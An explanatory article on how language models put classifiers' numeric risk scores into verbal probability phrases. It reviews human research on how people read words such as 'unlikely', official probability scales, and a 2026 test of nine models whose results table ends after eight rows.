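# How language models translate numeric risk scores into verbal hedges

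## The task of putting a classifier's score into words

Models that estimate risk produce numbers, but people who talk about risk often prefer words such as "unlikely" or "probable". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have begun to turn these numbers into words. They receive a probability that another model has calculated and write the explanation that a patient or a loan officer reads. Choosing words that convey the right probability is difficult because English has no agreed table that matches phrases to percentages.

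For example, a doctor might enter a patient's age, symptoms and blood results into a prediction tool, which returns a 15% probability that she has a certain disease. The tool is the upstream classifier, the statistical or AI model that runs before the language model, and the 15% is its risk score. The language model then receives the score and writes, "It is unlikely that you have this disease." The patient forms a belief about her chances from this sentence.

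### From score to belief

A classifier's score may be wrong before a language model puts it into words. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a tool developed where a disease is common can overstate the risk where it is rare. The score may also come without information needed to interpret it, such as the period it covers or how uncertain the estimate is, and no choice of wording can supply what is missing.

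Next, the language model picks a phrase, such as "unlikely". This is a probability phrase, a word or group of words that describes how likely something is. It is also a hedge, a broader term for any wording that weakens a claim, including "may" and "suggests". Researchers use "epistemic marker" for wording that signals how sure or unsure a speaker is, so the term also covers "certainly". The model picks phrases according to a number-to-word mapping, a rule that assigns phrases to probabilities. This rule need not be written down and may exist only as a pattern in the model's choices.

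Some loss of precision is unavoidable, since a hundred percentages have to share a handful of phrases, but the model can also make errors. It may write "very unlikely" where "unlikely" would do, or inconsistently write "unlikely" in one run and "possible" in the next for the same input. It may also choose a phrase that draws attention to the wrong outcome. "It is possible" draws attention to the presence of the disease and "it is doubtful" to its absence, even where a speaker could use either for similar odds. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, calls this property directionality. People also soften bad news out of tact, as in Teigen's example of a doctor who says that a tumour is "possibly" malignant while thinking that it probably is.

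The patient then turns the phrase back into a rough probability. Her word-to-number mapping may differ from the language model's, since people disagree widely about what such phrases mean, as the review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* documents.

If p is the score, f is the model's rule for putting it into words, and g is the patient's reading of those words, then her belief is g(f(p)) and the wording has changed the risk conveyed by g(f(p)) − p. Suppose the score is 15%. If the model writes "unlikely" and she takes that to mean about 25%, the wording has added ten percentage points. If it writes "very unlikely" and she takes that as 5%, the wording has removed ten. A fact-checker would not obviously mark either phrase as wrong.

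### Calibration, verbal calibration and faithfulness

In statistics, calibration describes how well a classifier's scores match actual outcomes. If a tool is calibrated, 15 out of every 100 patients with a score of 15% have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish this from discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to patients who have the disease than to patients who do not. A tool can rank patients well and still overstate every risk. They give the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. If it strongly overestimates the chance, it gives couples false hope, even if it ranks them well.

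Verbal calibration is the degree to which the chosen words reflect the size of a known number, in this case the classifier's score. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) call it simply "calibration" in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. This can cause confusion because the same word describes how well a classifier's scores match actual disease rates. A language model can convey a score accurately and still leave the patient misinformed. Suppose a patient's score is 15%, but 25 of every 100 patients with that score turn out to have the disease. If she reads the model's phrase as 15%, the phrase matches the score exactly, but she underestimates her risk by ten percentage points.

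The two errors can also cancel. With r for the real frequency, her total error is

g(f(p)) − r = [g(f(p)) − p] + [p − r],

the translation error plus the classifier's error. If the classifier reports 15% where the truth is 25%, and she reads "unlikely" as 25%, she ends up right by accident. Anyone who measured only her final belief would give the language model credit for a mistake that happened to offset another.

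Faithfulness leaves the classifier out altogether. It is the agreement between a language model's wording and the model's own confidence in its answer. For Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, an "I am confident" is faithful if the model would probably give the same answer when asked again. *MetaFaith* (2025) puts a number on the idea. It splits a response into N assertions A₁ to A_N and compares, for each, how decisive the wording is (dec) with how confident the model is (conf), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

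F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|.

A response scores 1 if the wording of every assertion exactly matches the model's confidence. This is a sensible goal for questions that a model answers from memory, such as a politician's year of birth.

The language model's own confidence that the patient has the disease is the wrong target for a sentence meant to report the classifier's score of 15%. Suppose the language model also has the patient's notes as input, and its own estimate is 60%. Wording that conveys 0.60, perhaps "probably", then gets a perfect F of 1 but overstates the classifier's score by 45 points. The correct report, which conveys 0.15, gets an F of only 0.55. The model's confidence that its input contains the figure 15% is separate from both estimates of disease. It may be close to 1, which justifies a firm sentence about the tool ("the tool estimates a low probability") but not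 about the disease. A designer might reasonably want the language model to flag its disagreement with the classifier, but this belongs in a separate statement, because changing the hedge without explanation hides both the score and the disagreement.

### How high the risk is and how firm the estimate is

Two patients can both have a risk score of 15%, but one score can be much less certain than the other. If developers had built the tool from another sample of the same size, the first patient's score might have been 14% or 16%, and the second's 9% or 27%. This spread is called predictive uncertainty, as distinct from likelihood, which is how high the risk is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that clinical tools should make the spread available, since most give only a single best guess.

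Cerda-Mardini and colleagues have a convenient recipe for building such cases. A Beta distribution is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, and they fix its shape with two quantities: the mode m, where the curve peaks, and a hypothetical sample size k, which behaves like the amount of evidence behind the estimate. The curve's two standard parameters follow as

α = m(k − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1.

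When m is 0.15 and k is 950, α is 143.2 and β is 806.8, and the central 95% of the curve lies between about 13% and 17%. Lowering k to 50 reduces α to 8.2 and β to 41.8. The peak stays at 15%, but the central 95% widens to between about 8% and 28%.

The difference matters most near the threshold for treatment. Suppose doctors treat this disease once the risk reaches 20%. Virtually none of the narrow curve lies above that line, but a little under a quarter of the wide one does. The model's estimate is more or less enough to decide against treating the first patient, while another test may be worth its cost for the second. Riley and colleagues propose using the share of the curve on each side of a threshold to judge whether a doctor needs more information.

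Even "15%" is slightly ambiguous. The wide curve is lopsided, so its mean is 16.4%, compared with 15.1% for the narrow one. A developer who reports means would therefore give the language model two different scores. The difference is usually trivial, but Riley and colleagues give an example where it matters. A man who would choose a prostate biopsy at a risk of 5% or more has a risk of 5.1% according to the fitted equation, but 4.7% if the mean of his uncertainty distribution is used instead.

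In ordinary language, the same words can express likelihood or uncertainty. "It is uncertain whether you have the disease" could mean that the risk is near 50%, or that the estimate is shaky whatever its size. British intelligence analysts avoid this ambiguity by using two vocabularies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains a Probability Yardstick, which ties seven sets of terms to ranges of probability, and separate ratings of high, moderate or low for how sound the basis of a judgement is. An analyst can therefore write that an attack is highly unlikely and that confidence in this judgement is low. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also use two vocabularies. They prompt for one phrase from a list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain" and another from a list running from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

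It is less clear whether the patient should hear the second phrase. Riley and colleagues do not want doctors to give it by default. Even if her risk is exactly 15%, she doesn't know whether she will be one of the 15 in 100 patients who have the outcome or one of the 85 who don't. Hearing that the estimate is also uncertain may confuse or frighten her more than it helps.

### What preserving strength can mean

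At a minimum, a higher score should never get a weaker phrase. A model that described risks of 5%, 15% and 40% as "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain" would meet this requirement but still overstate all three risks.

So the level has to be right as well, and whether it is right depends on the audience. Official scales, each written for its own readers, use very different words for the same 15%. Teigen lists the scales of the European Food Safety Authority, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and NATO. Two others are the British yardstick and the European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information for medicines, which sets terms for how often a side effect occurs.

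| Scale | Term for 15% | Range of the term |
|---|---|---|
| European Food Safety Authority | unlikely | 10–33% |
| IPCC | unlikely | 0–33% |
| NATO | unlikely | 10–40% |
| UK government | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| European Commission, side effects | very common | 10% or more |

The last row can differ from the others without being wrong, because it describes how many people who take a medicine get a side effect, and one in seven is a lot of people. But a patient may well read "very common" in a leaflet and "unlikely" in a chatbot's reply for the same number. Anyone measuring verbal calibration therefore has to name the scale or the group of readers they are measuring against.

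A model can get order and level roughly right and still be of little use if it has too few phrases to tell scores apart. If it wrote "unlikely" for every score under 50% and "likely" for the rest, it would never put two patients in the wrong order, but readers couldn't tell a 3% risk from a 45% one. In an extreme case described by Yona and colleagues, a system attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help readers identify the wrong answers. The number of phrases needed depends on the decision. If treatment starts at 20%, the IPCC's "unlikely" covers patients on both sides of the line. The British yardstick's "highly unlikely" stops at about the right place, but that yardstick has gaps between its terms, and none covers 22%.

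Designers might also want a model to use the same phrase for 15% whether the topic is rain or cancer. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires the same phrase when the same input is repeated. Using the same phrase across topics can also conflict with conveying the correct level. If readers take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when the event is grave, the model would have to vary its wording to convey 15% every time. Designers have to decide whether to hold fixed the phrase, which is much easier to check, or the probability readers infer from it.

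### Why use words at all

Designers have reasons to put a score into words, even though just printing "15%" would seem to avoid all this trouble. Health communicators who fear that patients will not understand numbers use words to get the gist across. Words are also familiar and unpretentious. Teigen remarks that it seems easier, and more fitting, for a physician to say that you "likely" have the flu than to come up with 70%. In lending, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, give a language model a borrower's default probability and a ranking of the factors behind it, because they consider numerical output alone hard for non-specialists to use.

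Another argument for words is that numbers look more exact than they are. The UK government gives this as its reason for using verbal terms in intelligence work, where most judgements do not rest on quantitative data. Teigen cites a more general version, the congruence principle of the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten, which holds that the precision of a statement should match the uncertainty of what it describes. The argument applies only partly to classifiers. A classifier's score does come from data, and for the patient with the narrow curve, a vague word discards real precision. For the patient with the wide curve, "15%" alone overstates the precision, but a range such as "8% to 28%" also avoids this and keeps more information than a word would.

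A percentage alone leaves out much of what readers need to interpret it. They need a time frame, because a 7% risk of breast cancer is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime, as *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* points out. They also need something to compare the number with, so *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* treats context and evaluative labels as a separate issue from stating the chance itself. How people respond to a risk also depends on their circumstances. Riley and colleagues imagine an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% that could plausibly be as high as 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might see no reason for a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might want more tests.

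Readers interpret a risk score themselves when nobody does it for them. *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* describes people who read and remembered their number but judged their risk largely from their existing beliefs and the risk factors on the page. A language model's wording also affects that judgment. "Your risk is 15%, so there is no need to worry" and "Your risk is 15%, which is high for your age" give the same number but will leave the patient with different beliefs about the risk.

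## How people use and read probability words

To judge whether "unlikely" is the right word for a 15% risk, a tester needs evidence on how people use and understand it. Intelligence analysts, statisticians and psychologists have collected such evidence since the 1960s. Much of their work began after colleagues agreed on a phrase and later found that they had meant different things by it.

### Kent's table of odds

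In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled because he had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the wording without noticing that they disagreed about its meaning. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

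Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. They first gave each of 11 phrases a number, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support or words could convey. Next they started with the numbers and used only five bands between certainty and impossibility.

| Phrase | Central value | Band |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| probable | 75% | 63–87% |
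| chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

A score of 15% falls in a gap in this table, too high for "almost certainly not" and too low for "probably not". Kent's own usage is also slightly inconsistent. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which he puts at 30%, but in a note to readers he explains "unlikely" as about a 25% chance.

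Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility" and "just possible". He admitted that people also use the word for a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent. Under his rule, a language model should never call a classifier's finding "possible", because the risk score always gives the odds.

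Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the "poets", thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too and will miss the meaning a careful writer intended, a point Kent found hard to answer. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and according to the CIA's later introduction to his essay, his efforts "did not prevail". The poets' argument applies equally to a chatbot, which can follow a table of phrases perfectly and still mislead a patient who has never seen the table.

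### Averages and individuals

Researchers after Kent asked larger groups of people what numbers they attached to probability words. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) compiled average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly, although the studies differed in their questions, instructions and contexts. "Never" and "impossible" averaged about 1%, "certain" 95% and "always" 98%. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages were steady enough to base a code on.

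They also found that modifiers such as "very" roughly halve the distance between a phrase and the end of the scale. Later data fit this well. The health review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools several studies and puts "likely" at 72%. Halving the remaining 28 points gives 86% for "very likely", close to the pooled figure of 84%.

"Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people, much as Kent had noticed. In the health review, its average ranged from 37% to 62% across samples, with a pooled value of 43%. If some readers take the word to mean "not ruled out" and others "improbable", 43% may describe neither group.

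Individual readers' interpretations vary far more than the averages do, even for ordinary phrases. In the few health studies that reported the range of individual answers, people put "unlikely" anywhere from 0% to 85% and "very likely" anywhere from 20% to 100%. A model could therefore match the average and still mislead many of its readers. For example, if half of a group reads "unlikely" as 5% and the other half reads it as 25%, the average is 15%, although no one in the group reads it as 15%.

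In most of these studies, people read a phrase and give a number, which is the patient's task. A language model has to choose a phrase for a number. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people which numbers suited each of 18 expressions, and which expressions suited each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The two sets of results agreed closely, so a designer can reasonably use data on how groups read phrases to decide which phrase a model should write.

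Reagan and colleagues also found that most positive expressions lie closer to 50% than their negative counterparts do. The health review shows the same pattern, with "likely" averaging 72%, or 22 points above the midpoint, and "unlikely" averaging 18%, or 32 points below it. Official scales are usually symmetrical. A designer who set "likely" at 72% and "unlikely" equally far below the midpoint would put "unlikely" at 28%, ten points higher than these readers did.

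### A phrase as a curve

Most people would accept "unlikely" for a range of probabilities, some of which suit it better than others, but an average places the phrase at a single point. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues (1986) therefore described each phrase with a membership function, a curve that shows how well the phrase describes each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). They drew the curves from people's judgements of how well a phrase described a series of probabilities. The method needs a great many answers from each person.

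Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used a quicker version. They asked each participant for the lowest, best and highest probability that a phrase could mean, and joined the three points into a triangle. With L, B and U for those answers, the membership value of a probability p is

μ(p) = (p − L)/(B − L) between L and B,

μ(p) = (U − p)/(U − B) between B and U,

and 0 everywhere else. Take two invented readers, Anna and Ben, and a risk of 15%.

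| Reader | Phrase | Lowest | Best | Highest | Membership at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | unlikely | 5% | 20% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Anna | very unlikely | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Ben | unlikely | 10% | 30% | 45% | 0.25 |
| Ben | very unlikely | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0 |

For Anna, 15% is two-thirds of the way from her lowest value for "unlikely" to her best one, so μ = 10/15 = 0.67. Averaged over both readers, "unlikely" scores 0.46 and "very unlikely" 0.25, so "unlikely" is the better choice. The two average curves cross at about 14%, and a vocabulary built for these two readers would switch phrases there. That vocabulary would still work badly for Ben, because neither phrase suits 15% well for him.

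Wintle and colleagues applied the method to 809 people and seven phrases. They also tried a simpler method that counts only best estimates, not the lowest and highest answers. The results were similar, although the triangles gave narrower and more extreme ranges for the phrases at the ends of the scale. The curves are useful for testing a model because they allow partial credit. For Anna, "very unlikely" is a worse choice than "unlikely" for 15%, but it is hardly an error.

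### Directionality

Two phrases can convey about the same probability and still lead people to opposite decisions, because one draws attention to the event and the other to its absence. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed this with a story about a patient considering a controversial migraine treatment. As Teigen describes it, nearly all the participants who learned that there was "some possibility" that the treatment would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who learned that it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. People placed both phrases at about 30–35%. Among participants who received a number instead, 58% recommended the treatment.

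Researchers test a phrase's directionality by asking people to finish a sentence such as "It is doubtful that she will win, because ..." and checking whether they give reasons for winning or for losing. "Doubtful" and "uncertain" produce reasons against, while "a chance" produces reasons in favour, even though it may stand for a low probability. "A small chance" and "doubtful" can therefore mean the same number but suggest opposite conclusions. Teigen adds that some phrases of this kind are ambiguous. "A small probability" is still a probability, but "the probability is small" stresses the smallness and probably steers people towards reasons against.

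Speakers choose between positive and negative phrasing partly by comparing the probability with what people believed before. They tend to call an event with a 60% probability "probable" if the figure has risen from 30%, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%. A language model that receives only the final score can't make this choice sensibly, because its input doesn't include what the patient expected.

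Directional phrases also act as advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, told 258 participants about a financial adviser's forecast for a stock. Some versions called a large rise "unlikely", and others gave it "about a 20% chance". Participants found the adviser more credible with the number if the stock then rose, and with the word if it fell. The format made no difference for forecasts of "likely" or "about a 70% chance", which both seem to favour buying. Collins and Mandel attribute the pattern to people hearing "unlikely" as advice not to buy.

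In a second experiment, words made the implied recommendation clearer and numbers made the probability clearer. The researchers suggest that experts use numbers for forecasts and give advice separately, with reasons. For the patient with a 15% risk, "It is unlikely that you have this disease" may amount to advice not to worry, which was not part of the classifier's output. Asking readers only for a percentage would not detect this implied advice.

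### Severity and base rates

People also interpret the same probability word differently depending on the event it describes. In a study of 85 students, Weber and Hilton (1990) found that interpretations depended on how severe an event seemed and how common the students thought such events were (the perceived base rate). Someone told that a headache is "likely" after an injection may think of a higher probability than someone told that a seizure is "likely", because headaches are much more common.

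People often seem to read a higher probability into the same phrase just because the outcome is more severe. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, describe an earlier experiment in which a rise in sea level was called "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". People gave the phrase a higher probability when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island. This may be because underestimating a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people err on the high side.

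The health review found a small difference in the opposite direction. "Common" averaged 43% for severe events and 50% for mild ones, and "rare" averaged 10% and 14%. Base rates may explain this, because most people know that severe side effects happen less often than mild ones, which could outweigh any tendency to overestimate grave risks. The review did not test that explanation, and each of its averages rests on only three studies. Designers therefore have no general correction to apply, such as always choosing a weaker phrase for a graver disease.

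Severity influences speakers too. Liefgreen and colleagues studied 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia, whose task closely resembled the language model's. The forecasters received a numerical likelihood and a description of the impact, then chose a warning from a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. Overall, they chose higher likelihood levels for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same numerical probability, even though the grid had a separate scale for severity.

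In the main study, the effect appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, while in a smaller pilot it appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In an exploratory analysis, forecasters in all four countries chose higher likelihoods for impacts they themselves rated as more severe. Doctors who soften a diagnosis out of tact instead choose words that suggest a lower likelihood. If language models learn from both kinds of writing, copying it gives them no consistent rule for describing serious risks.

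### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

People tend to prefer words when they state a probability and numbers when they receive one, a pattern psychologists call the communication mode preference paradox. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) cites a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. The health review cites a survey in which family physicians used numbers or quantitative graphics for cardiovascular risk in only 27% of visits.

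The review found 12 samples of patients and members of the public whom researchers had asked how they preferred to be told about probabilities. In ten of them, a majority wanted numbers, either alone or with words. In the other two, 53% of a group of mothers preferred words for information about newborn care, and 52% of a group of women with breast cancer preferred them for the risks of treatment. Teigen notes that the preference for numbers weakens when the probabilities are imprecise.

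Mandel and Irwin note that people may choose words over numbers because words are convenient, because they doubt the audience can handle figures, or because a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong. Only the doubt about the audience applies to a language model with a risk score, because the classifier has already produced the number. The survey evidence suggests that this doubt is often misplaced, at least about what patients want.

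### Three fixed scales

Organisations that keep using probability words often try to define them in a table, as Kent did. The US intelligence community's table is in a directive known as ICD 203. The table below shows its terms alongside the full IPCC scale and the European Commission's terms for side effects. Each column lists terms from lowest to highest, and terms in the same row do not correspond.

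| ICD 203 | IPCC | European drug labels |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | very rare, under 0.01% |
| very unlikely, 5–20% | very unlikely, 0–10% | rare, 0.01–0.1% |
| unlikely, 20–45% | unlikely, 0–33% | uncommon, 0.1–1% |
| roughly even chance, 45–55% | about as likely as not, 33–66% | common, 1–10% |
| likely, 55–80% | likely, 66–100% | very common, 10% or more |
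| very likely, 80–95% | very likely, 90–100% | |
| almost certainly, 95–99% | virtually certain, 99–100% | |

A 15% risk is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but "very unlikely" under ICD 203. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 7% risk is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Wintle and colleagues point out that readers can easily get this wrong, for instance by assuming "likely" stops where "very likely" begins.

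Their main experiment tested whether people understand the ICD 203 terms as the directive intends, and whether showing the numerical ranges helps. They gave 924 participants eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants stated the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. Another could open the full table through a link, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets beside the phrase.

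The measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two ranges. For example, if a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the directive defines it as 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points (5% to 15%) and together span 19 points (1% to 20%). The overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
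|---|---|---|
| words only | 32% | 59% |
| link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hover text did little, largely because people ignored them. Only 47% of the group with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. This suggests that putting definitions in a help page may not help much.

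The 32% for words alone understates agreement. Mandel and Irwin object that the overlap measure penalises people for being precise. If the official range is 40–60% and a reader answers 45–55%, the overlap is only 50%, although the whole answer lies inside the range. When they reanalysed the data with a measure without this penalty, agreement rose in every group, but the effect of the format stayed the same. The participants were volunteers who had signed up to hear about a research project, and more than half were Australian, so the exact percentages may not apply to hospital patients.

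Of the four phrases in the experiment, agreement was lowest for "unlikely". The best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". A model that reports mostly low risks has to use the phrases that readers disagree about most.

### The drug-label terms

The European drug-label terms fit readers' intuitions much worse. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the numerical equivalent. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Numbers brought the average estimate for "common" within the official band, but the estimate for "rare" was still more than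 twenty times the official upper limit.

*Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis with data from ten studies on how people estimate side-effect risk, found that estimates were about 35 percentage points higher when people read the word "common" than when they read a number, and about 10 points higher for "rare". Depending on the study, between 9% and 50% of participants who received numbers gave the correct probability. In the survey *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?*, 45% of 1,003 adults in England thought that they themselves were likely or very likely to get a "common" side effect.

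Printing the number beside the word does not always help. In a trial of 339 people by Yang and colleagues, the word and number together produced higher estimates than the number alone for every side effect of a cancer drug, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. Mandel and Irwin found no such harm when they gave 1,202 people forecasts based on NATO's scale. The number worked better than the word alone, with or without the word beside it, and adding the word brought no further benefit.

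These results are compatible if the effect of the word depends on how closely its usual meaning matches the number. NATO defines "likely" as 60–90%, which is close to what people already understand by the word, so the two formats convey much the same thing. Most people associate "common" with a much larger number than "up to 1 in 10", and adding the word seems to raise their estimates.

### Choosing a human standard

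The average reading of "unlikely" depends on the reader and the context. Wintle and colleagues measured the average for the word on its own and in intelligence reports, using largely the same pool of people. They compare these averages with a result from David Budescu and colleagues, whose participants read sentences from IPCC reports. The last column shows the translation error if a model writes "unlikely" for a score of 15% and the reader takes the word to mean the average value.

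| Setting | Average reading of "unlikely" | Error for a score of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| health studies, pooled | 18% | +3 points |
| the phrase on its own | 22% | +7 points |
| sentences from intelligence reports | 29% | +14 points |
| sentences from IPCC reports | 44% | +29 points |

Some of this variation comes from differences in method, and many participants in the last two settings had access to official ranges while they answered. Even so, a tester could use the first row to show that the model conveys the risk almost perfectly, or the last row to show that it overstates the risk almost threefold. Under ICD 203, the model used the wrong term, because 15% is "very unlikely."

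No single human standard can determine whether a model has chosen the right probability word for a risk score, so anyone testing a model has to specify both the kind of event and the audience. For a chatbot that talks to patients, the obvious standard is how patients interpret the words, and the spread of their answers matters as much as the average.

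## Nine models describing simulated risk predictions

In July 2026, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether nine language models use stronger phrases for higher numbers. They gave each model simulated output from an upstream classifier and had it choose one phrase for the likelihood and one for the uncertainty. Scoring the order of the phrases doesn't require a human standard for what each one means, because a model that calls a 15% risk "likely" and a 60% risk "unlikely" is wrong on any scale. The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether language models can put another model's risk scores into words. GPT-5.4 ordered the likelihoods almost perfectly, but most of the others did poorly, and none of the nine did well on uncertainty.

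### What the models saw

The researchers simulated the predictions using Beta curves like the narrow and wide ones for the two patients with a 15% risk. They combined ten modes (peaks), from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, with ten values of k (the amount of evidence), from 50 to 950 in steps of 100, to get 100 curves. They then drew 100 random probabilities from each curve. Some real classifiers also produce many probabilities for a single case. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, a neural network runs many times on the same case with random parts of it switched off, and the spread of the answers indicates how uncertain it is.

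The prompt listed the 100 draws ("0.08, 0.06, 0.12" and so on) without giving the mode or k. It also contained two lists of seven phrases, one for likelihood and one for uncertainty, and an instruction to reply only with the chosen words. The likelihood phrases were those of the IPCC scale, and the uncertainty phrases included "highly certain", "somewhat certain" and "considerably uncertain".

Each set of draws appeared in six contexts: a catastrophic flood, a cancer diagnosis, anaphylactic shock after a painkiller, a bet, a restaurant recommendation and a sighting of the northern lights. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next word. They used ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9 and repeated every prompt ten times, so each model gave 60,000 answers. Software restricted the models to the listed phrases, and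 nearly all the answers were valid.

The researchers wrote ten versions of the instructions, randomly assigned one to each scenario, and used it for all ten repetitions of that scenario. A model sensitive to the wording of the instructions could therefore give the same description in every repetition and still put the risks in the wrong order across scenarios.

### Scoring the order

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call their main measure a calibration score, but it measures whether the predictions follow the order of the phrases. They adapted it from the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether values rise across ordered groups. Here each phrase is a group, and the values are the modes of the predictions described with that phrase.

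The calculation compares every pair of predictions with different phrases. With x for the mode that got the weaker phrase and y for the mode that got the stronger one, a pair earns

φ(x, y) = 1 if y > x, 0.5 if y = x, and 0 if y < x.

J is the sum over all pairs, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives a value between 0 and 1. For example, a model might describe six predictions as follows.

| Phrase | Modes it describes |
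|---|---|
| very unlikely | 5%, 25% |
| unlikely | 15%, 35% |
| likely | 35%, 75% |

Three of the four pairs between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" are in the right order, so they earn 3 points. The fourth earns none because the model called 25% "very unlikely" and 15% "unlikely". All four pairs between "very unlikely" and "likely" are in the right order and earn 4. The four between "unlikely" and "likely" earn 3.5 because one pair is tied at 35%. The total is 10.5 out of 12, or 0.875.

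A model could get a high value by using only two phrases and hardly ever confusing them, so the researchers added a penalty for unused vocabulary. If the model uses g of the seven phrases, the final score is

(J / J_max) × log g / log 7.

The model in the example used three phrases, which makes the factor 0.56 and reduces its score to 0.49. If a model's phrases have no relation to the risk, about half of the pairs will be in the right order by chance. The formula therefore gives these benchmarks:

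| Phrases used | Score for perfect order | Score for phrases unrelated to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The scores are hard to interpret without these benchmarks, because a middling score can come from a model that chooses well among a few phrases or from one that chooses at random among many. A model that picks at random from all seven phrases scores 0.50, which is higher than a model can score with only two phrases, even if it uses them perfectly.

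### Scoring consistency

The consistency score is the share of answer pairs that match when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. If a model answers "unlikely" in eight of ten runs and "very unlikely" in the other two, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, for a score of 0.64. The measure comes from Kolena's *Consistency Score*, where a second language model judges whether two free-text answers support each other. When answers come from a fixed list of phrases, checking whether two answers are identical is enough.

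Like the original, this version gives a perfect score to a model that repeats the same mistake. A model that answered "likely" to every prompt would score 1.00 for consistency and 0 for ordering.

### Results

Six of the nine models are small open ones with four to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The other three are Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial one, and GPT-5.4, a large commercial one. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026). The table gives averages over all contexts and temperatures.

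| Model | Likelihood: order | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: order | Uncertainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
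| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
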